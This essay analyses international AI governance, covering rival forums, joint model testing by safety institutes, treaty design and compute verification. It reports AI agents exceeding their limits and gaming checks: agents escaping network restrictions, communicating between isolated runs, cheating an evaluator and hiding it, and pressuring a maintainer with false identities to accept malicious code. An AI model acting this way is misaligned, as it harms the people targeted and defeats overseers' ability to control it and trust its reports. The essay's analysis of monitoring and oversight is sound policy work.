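Two papers question whether AI is a single subject. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that a regime complex fits ordinary commercial AI reasonably well, but that the most advanced AI forms a separate sphere with its own logic. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares policy language in the United States, the EU and China and concludes that the three are governing different things under the name of AI safety. If that is right, putting them all in one organisation would only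 move the disagreement into that organisation. But official language is an imperfect guide to how much they disagree, since people who test models may agree about a dangerous capability even if their governments describe it differently.

### Forum shopping

Both leading powers seem to choose forums that suit them. The United States opposed the list of members for the UN panel but stayed in the network of institutes, where it has more influence. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network confirmed a new mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, having dropped the word "safety" from its name as the American and British institutes had already done. The American institute hosted the meeting, and its parent agency,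 NIST (2026), said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

China set up its own forum, WAICO. Guey and colleagues describe this as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states create a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. They scored 15 AI bodies and texts, adding points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting points for emphasis on rights and safety. The average score was −1.25 for the four that admit members by shared values and about +1.1 for the four open to every state.

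This is weaker evidence of two rival camps than it appears, because two of the four open ones are China's own and the other two average only +0.5. The split also results partly from the formula, which counts safety as the opposite of development. An organisation that gave full weight to all five aims would score +1 and appear to be on the development side.

Guey and colleagues scored WAICO before it had any members. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The news site Arab48 reported that the founders also include ten African countries, Brazil and Serbia.

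Brazil and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which now works within the OECD and bases membership on shared democratic values. So a country can join China's organisation without leaving a Western one. The UN did not treat WAICO as a rival either. Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

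WAICO could weaken safety rules later if states use it as an excuse to refuse stricter ones. There is no sign of that yet, and the founding agreement lists safety among its aims.

### Duplicate reports and missing ones

A large American developer may now publish a safety framework for the Seoul pledges, answer the OECD's questions, document its models for the European Commission and send risk summaries to California. Much of the content presumably overlaps. The work is probably a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing power, and Anthropic already uses a single procedure for European and Californian incident reports. Small companies and small governments have more reason to complain.

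The gaps between the bodies are more serious than the overlaps. The UN panel covers only civilian AI, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. The military summits are meant to fill that gap, but neither the United States nor China signed the latest text.

Another gap concerns AI agents that exceed their instructions during testing. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or projects in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but he refused. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure does not show how often ordinary products fail.

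In October, three American agencies published voluntary practices for such "control incidents". The article argues that the world still has no common record of them. European law does not reliably provide one either. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

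A common record of incidents can reveal patterns that don't show up in any one country's reports. Suppose a flaw in a popular training method causes six incidents, and companies report two to each of three national regulators. If an analyst needs four cases to recognise the flaw, none of the regulators will find it, even though together they have more than enough evidence.

A central body would not automatically close this gap, because companies would still have to notice incidents and governments would have to let them share the details. Several regulators could also close it if they used the same reporting form and exchanged the reports they received.

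### Are small groups quicker?

The network of institutes moved faster than the UN panel. Leaders backed the idea of cooperation between institutes at Seoul in May 2024, and by November three institutes had tested a model together. Governments promised the UN panel in September 2024, created it in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026. Its first report came out that July, almost two years after the promise.

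This fits the theory, although the institutes had an easier task. They already had staff, and they began with public tests of a model anyone could download. The UN had to negotiate a new body and choose its members.

Once it existed, the panel also worked fairly quickly, publishing its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A small group of experts who don't need governments to approve each finding can evidently work fast even inside an organisation of 193 states.

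### What the joint tests found

The institutes have published three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They gave it school mathematics problems and a reading test that included questions with no answer in the text.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
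|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mathematics, after comparing code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading score, out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The American, British and Singaporean testers had all used the same model, so the differences came from their methods. In mathematics, they traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. In reading, the Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to the model. A law restricting models that scored above 80 on the reading test would have applied to this one in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore.

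That is good evidence that separate bodies can produce conflicting standards, but it also supports having more than one tester. If Singapore had been the world's only institute, its 89.9% would probably have gone unchallenged, because nobody would have had another figure to compare it with. The comparison was useful because the three institutes shared their code and records, which rival institutes might have kept secret.

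The second test covered conversations in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes as the network's largest, moved on to AI agents. One part tested whether two models, acting as agents in nine languages, would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. They behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversation test. The models and tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

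The institutes also asked two other models to judge the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. Governments that automate their safety tests this way could miss unsafe behaviour.

In the cybersecurity tests, the British, Australian and EU testers found that doubling the amount of text an agent could use produced almost no extra successes. They also found that faults in the test computers affected 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the agents may have been more capable than their scores suggested.

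Institutes with fewer resources still depended on the others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's part in the three tests. The institutes that led the tests also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from reviewing results to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part does not give an institute the power to run its own evaluations.

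The tests were meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The third report does not name the models, so customers and regulators cannot act on the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first shared guidance, may have a more lasting benefit. It covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and find errors, and anyone can use it, including a Chinese developer.

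The United States helped lead the first test but did not take part in the other two. It remains one of the network's ten members, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The others could continue without it because they mostly tested open-weight models. Testing an unreleased American model would be much harder without its developer's help.

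### The UN panel's first brief

The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, deals with loss of control, by which it means that people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It reports that between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a person directing the individual steps.

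The panel distinguishes this from an ordinary mistake. A system that answers wrongly out of ignorance may improve as it becomes more capable. But if a system is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, better planning can make the problem worse, according to passages of the brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it says that stopping these agents does not guarantee that more capable ones can be controlled.

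In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would put more weight on the company's legal liability. The panel did say the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. It still matters for cooperation, because the United States could make its developers liable without any other country's help, while research into why agents adopt unwanted goals would benefit from evidence from every country.

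The panel relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed, an investigation by METR and other published research, and had no evidence of its own. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports that the panel's July report found a similar problem with safety tools, which often depend on limited test data that companies choose to release. The brief gives governments, including those with no AI institute, a common account of the incident. It makes no recommendations, and it is too early to say whether any government has changed its rules because of it.

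### Sharing or competing?

The number of bodies is a poor predictor of how well they work. The institutes ran their largest joint test and wrote their first shared guidance while China was proposing and founding WAICO. WAICO did not stop this work, because the institutes were sharing methods and did not need to compete for members.

Whether bodies share evidence or compete therefore explains more than how many bodies there are, but it does not explain everything. Governments have been much slower to share incident reports, which are also evidence but are more likely than testing methods to embarrass a company or reveal a weakness. The institutes may have succeeded mainly because they asked so little of one another. Neither competition nor the number of bodies obviously explains why the United States missed the last two tests.

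Research on international lending gives stronger evidence that competition can lead an established institution to relax its standards. Diego Hernandez (2017) studied 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans when a country also received Chinese aid. Each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid went with about 15% fewer conditions. Some of those conditions may have been unwise, so having fewer was not necessarily worse.

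AI bodies do not yet offer much that resembles a loan. That could change if WAICO gave poorer countries computing power or models without attaching safety requirements. A Western or UN fund with such requirements might then face pressure to drop them.

Richard Clark (2021) also studied international lenders, and found that they cooperated more when their leading member states were political allies. If the same is true of AI bodies, whether two of them cooperate or compete depends largely on relations between the powers behind them. The OECD and the network of institutes would work together easily, and WAICO would probably stay apart from both until relations between the United States and China improved. If WAICO writes its own testing methods instead of using those the network has published, that will be an early sign that it is staying apart.

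## How can an agreement work before every power has joined?

Governments that want an AI agreement cannot make the United States or China sign it, but they can set its rules on who can block a decision, when duties begin, how members check on one another and how to treat states that stay out. These rules affect what the agreement can do in its first years and whether a missing power could join later.

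### The cost of consensus

Talks on autonomous weapons show what can happen when every state has a veto. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, raised the subject in 2013, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg. The next year, governments began discussing it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially inhumane weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

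In December 2021 most members wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The members settled for ten more days of talks the following year.

An expert group later spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. When it finished in September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were members of the convention, or 55% of its membership. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to the text. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or whether the weapons are predictable and reliable.

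WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed in November to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. The members agreed to a weaker plan, which is to "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

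Russia led the opposition to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. The United States also hesitated to accept a binding treaty, although its delegates looked for a compromise. They mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of these weapons in Shenzhen that week, but the talks did not persuade the United States to support a binding rule. China and Iran were open to a new protocol. The position of Britain, France and Germany is unclear, because the article lists them among the states that wanted a non-binding text but also reports that European states were open to a protocol.

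Consensus allowed Russia and the United States to delay and weaken the rules for states that did want a treaty, although a majority vote would not have made either power accept one. The delay and weaker rules may be worth accepting if the reluctant powers eventually agree to something useful, but the convention's record is poor. Its members have not banned a new kind of weapon since blinding lasers in 1995, although in 2003 they agreed on rules for clearing unexploded munitions.

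### Leaving the forum

On the day talks on autonomous weapons ended under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking "the issue elsewhere". Willing states could negotiate among themselves, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In October 1996, months after the same convention had produced weak rules on landmines, Canada invited governments to return the following year to sign a ban, and more than 120 did.

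States can also use the UN General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations or adopt a finished treaty. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013, but Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

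Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have supported resolutions on autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for negotiations. Russia has argued since 2023 that such resolutions undermine the existing talks, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. This argument serves Russia's interests because it has a veto in those talks, but a second forum does make it easier for states to choose whichever forum suits them.

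A majority can also adopt texts that many important states reject. The Russian outlet CNews reported that in November 2026 another Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on wider access to AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Several Western states objected to its language on sharing technology. Such resolutions do not bind the states that voted against them.

For autonomous weapons, a treaty made elsewhere is probably worth having, because each army's restraint protects some people whatever other armies do. It would almost certainly start without Russia, and probably without the United States. China may be easier to attract. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among the countries that wanted new law, though China wanted that law to cover only the use of these weapons. A treaty that let members keep developing them would restrict less, but it might bring in one of the world's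 largest armies.

### When the duties begin

An agreement also needs a rule for when it takes effect. The table compares four such rules.

| Duties begin | Example | While major powers are missing |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Signatories can act immediately, but nobody can enforce their promises |
| After a number of ratifications | Council of Europe convention on AI, which needs five | The treaty binds its members, however little AI they develop |
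| When members account for a share of the problem | Kyoto Protocol, which needed 55 states with 55% of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | States with a large share can bargain over joining |
| When named states ratify | Nuclear test ban, which needs 44 named states | Nobody has a binding duty until the last one ratifies |

A treaty that requires few ratifications can still be slow to take effect. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five, and a year after it opened for signature it had none. Five states with no frontier developers could also bring it into force, so reaching the required number would not mean that the treaty covered much AI.

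A rule based on shares avoids that problem but can give one state great bargaining power. The United States had about 36% of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's 55% threshold, and Russia had about 17%. After the United States refused to ratify, the other countries could reach only about 47% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

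For AI, a rule based on computing power would give the United States an even stronger position. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If an agreement could start only once its members had more than 28% of this computing power, it could not start without the United States. If the threshold were more than about 18%, it would need at least one of the two countries.

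Requiring particular states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect works best when those states already want the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states. The three powers had promoted the treaty, and it took effect in 1970, less than two years after opening for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, required ratification by a group of states that included India, which had already said it would not sign.

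The most detailed draft treaty on frontier AI depends in practice on two powers. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model needs extra safety rules. They would also put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a registered and monitored site.

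The limit on groups of chips makes the training limit much harder to break secretly. Running at about 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100 chips would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, while 750 would need less than six weeks. The MIRI team thinks these measures would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them now. But it acknowledges that the political will is lacking and that better training methods could make the limits less effective.

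Without the United States and China, such a ban would stop little training, so an AI agreement could delay any limit on training until both have ratified. It could still require incident reports and shared tests from the day each state joins. The states that signed the test ban did something similar when they built its monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. States that joined early would lose little, because they would not be restricting their own developers while a rival continued.

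### Promises that depend on others

A government that fears acting alone can make its promise conditional on others acting too. In 2007 the EU promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries did enough. It never raised its target to 30%. The condition gave other governments a reason to act, but it left the EU to judge which cuts were comparable and how much was enough.

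Companies also make conditional promises. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Anthropic's newer policy, whether the company pauses similarly depends on its lead over competitors. Such conditions protect a careful company from losing to less careful rivals, but if every company has them, one release without adequate safeguards could let them all relax their requirements.

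Two rivals can also take turns making voluntary commitments. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. The exchange removed thousands of weapons from service, although American officials later said that Russia had not done everything it promised. By then the Cold War was ending and both countries had many more of these weapons than they needed, so going first carried little risk.

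For AI the risk could be larger, depending on how soon each side would notice cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma from Gan's paper, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it races alone and 1.0 if both race. Suppose two countries agree to pause for a year, and each promises to resume as soon as it sees the other racing. If the payoffs build up evenly, a country that cheats from the first day and is caught after four months gets 3.2 for a third of the year and 1.0 for the rest. That averages about 1.7, less than the 2.5 it would have got by keeping its promise. A cheater comes out ahead only if it goes unnoticed for more than about eight months.

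The real limit could be much shorter, because the payoffs may not build up evenly over time. If a few months of secret work could give one country a lasting advantage, discovering the work afterwards would not help much.

Each side therefore has to be able to tell quickly whether the other has met the condition. "We will be careful if they are" doesn't allow this, because care inside a laboratory is almost invisible from abroad. "We will stop building large data centres if they do" is much easier to check. "We will admit inspectors if they do" is easier still, because a government knows at once whether its inspectors have been let in.

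### What can members check?

Members can check some things about a state without its consent, but they need its cooperation to find out how its chips are being used. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction. The table lists the main methods and how far anyone has tested them.

| Method | Needs consent? | What it can reveal | Experience so far |
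|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Large data centres and their cooling equipment | In use |
| Power use | Not always | The rough scale of a site | In use, with gaps |
| Chip sales and customs data | Not from the buyer's state | Where new chips went | In use, but smuggling occurs |
| Spies and whistleblowers | No | Secret sites and plans | Long used for weapons, unproven for AI treaties |
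| Data-centre inspection | Yes | The number and type of chips | Familiar from nuclear treaties, untested for an AI treaty |
| Chip location checks | Usually | Whether a chip has moved | Early products |
| Workload checks | Yes | What the chips calculated | Research and prototypes |

The largest sites are easy to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and Epoch AI already estimates the size of such centres from satellite images and building permits. But the 750 H100s that could break MIRI's training limit in six weeks use only about one megawatt, which is not unusual for a commercial building, so members could not rely on satellites to enforce that limit.

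They would need to know where the chips are, and existing records are incomplete. By Epoch's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for 880 groups of that size. Sellers could record the serial number of every chip they sell from now on, and inspectors could check those numbers against the machines in each building. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that can estimate where its chips are, but customers choose whether to install it.

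Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to check what the chips are used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model and records a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. Inspectors later choose some of the saved copies at random, repeat the training calculations that followed each one, and check whether they produce the next copy.

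Inspectors would not have to repeat the whole training run. If a developer divides its records into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 20, inspectors who check 100 at random have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false interval. But the method can detect cheating only on chips that inspectors know about. It also has to allow for small differences between computers and keep inspectors from learning trade secrets.

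*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor them, and protection for whistleblowers. If one failed, others might still detect cheating. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use these approaches to verify rules on large-scale AI, but they warn that many of the technologies have not been built or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. The same is true of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are tamper-resistant controls on chips. No pair of rival governments has yet used any of these methods to check an AI treaty.

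False alarms would be a problem even if the monitoring methods worked well. Suppose a member has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and monitoring catches 90% of cheats but also raises a false alarm in 10% of honest years. Over 1,000 such years, monitoring would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If an alarm automatically ended the agreement, it would usually end because of a mistake. Using alarms to trigger inspections first would be safer.

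A coalition without the United States or China could still watch them using satellites, customs records and its own intelligence, but it could not inspect a data centre in either country without permission. The coalition could practise inspections and workload checks on its members' data centres, which would show whether the methods work before anyone has to rely on them to check a rival.

### Inducements, exclusion and threats

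Members can offer outsiders access to models and computing power, help with testing or a vote on future rules in return for joining. Such offers matter most to countries without frontier companies. Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that developing countries had asked whether talk of AI safety was a way to block their access to the technology, though she sees more agreement on safety now. An offer of computing power could ease these countries' suspicion, but it would mean little to the United States, which already has most of the chips. China wants chips, but the current American government is unlikely to allow that offer.

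Excluding outsiders costs members less money, but it works only if the coalition has something the outsiders want. The MIRI draft would keep AI chips away from states that did not join, which could work if the United States were a member. Without it, the other members would have to impose trade penalties, and Washington would probably retaliate. Withholding some test results and security warnings would be safer for members, but it would also leave outsiders less able to prevent accidents that could harm members.

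The most extreme approach is to threaten an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI data company Scale AI, describe a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain control over the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and secret interference in training, then attack the data centres' computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they suggest making clear what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

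This kind of deterrence needs no treaty, so it could restrain a power that refused to sign anything. But it works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time, can stop it, and can credibly threaten to do so.

Critics doubt that states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a state may not be able to tell when a rival's ordinary AI research has become a bid for dominance. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also question whether attacks could reliably stop a rival's project and whether a state would risk war with a nuclear power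 to try.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a threat can deter without being certain to succeed, and that governments can make the limits clearer by talking to each other. They are right that a country would hesitate to pursue a project that its rivals might destroy. But accidents are a serious problem for this plan. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing could easily mistake the break-in for American sabotage and retaliate.

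The threat of force is also of little use to a coalition of middle-sized states. The American government would not believe a threat from Norway to bomb a data centre in Virginia, for example. Even the MIRI draft, which would allow members to take forceful action against a state close to building superintelligence, assumes that the two strongest powers are on the members' side.

### Three ways to begin

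Governments and campaigners have proposed three agreements that could begin small and grow. They differ in how much they require and who must join at the start.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Such a treaty would set broad principles and create institutions, and members could then add more specific rules in later agreements (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Balakrishnan thinks it is too late for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He instead wants rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems can do and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

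He cited the International Telecommunication Union as an example for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as one for verification. According to Biometric Update, he would start more modestly, with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and cross-border incident reports. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the Assembly to open negotiations, though they cannot commit their governments.

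A framework convention makes it easier to add limits later, but members still have to want them, and results have differed widely. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer contained no limits on chemicals, but it led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. The UN climate convention took 15 months to negotiate and almost two more years to take effect. Both the United States and China joined it, but world emissions kept rising.

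Guterres wants the framework he called for in Barbados to be in place within a year. Because it would not be a treaty, governments could start without waiting for ratifications, but nobody could make them continue. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. His record with deadlines is discouraging, since he had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

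The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has the most ambitious timetable. In September 2025 its supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), called for an international agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Their examples of possible prohibitions include banning AI from making nuclear launch decisions, killing people without meaningful human control, or deceiving users into thinking it is human. The campaign does not endorse any particular prohibition and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

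The campaign argues that red lines are feasible because even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Rivals may share that general aim, but the weapons talks failed over one of the campaign's example red lines. Another example, a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, is already in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted. But the recommendation is not binding, so it meets the campaign's demand for agreement but not for enforcement.

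| Proposal | Could it start without both powers? | What it could do then |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework convention | Yes, if an Assembly majority opens negotiations and enough states ratify | Share incident reports, compare tests and create an institution that others could join |
| Guterres's framework | Yes, though it would depend on voluntary cooperation | Arrange independent evaluation in willing countries |
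| Red lines | Partly | Ban uses such as impersonation within members' territory, but not stop foreign laboratories from building dangerous systems |

Singapore's proposal seems the most useful place to start without the two leading powers. Its first steps do not require members to slow down while others advance, and they would help even a small group. For example, if an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian system again, Australia could warn the other members the same day, even if neither OpenAI nor the American government had told anyone.

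But members would still have to decide whether to accept one another's evaluations and whether the new body could enforce anything itself. They would also have little to evaluate unless American and Chinese companies gave them access to unreleased models. The EU can demand some of that access as a condition of selling in its market, but most possible members cannot.

The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, before the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The meeting could show whether any government is ready to sponsor the resolution that would open negotiations.
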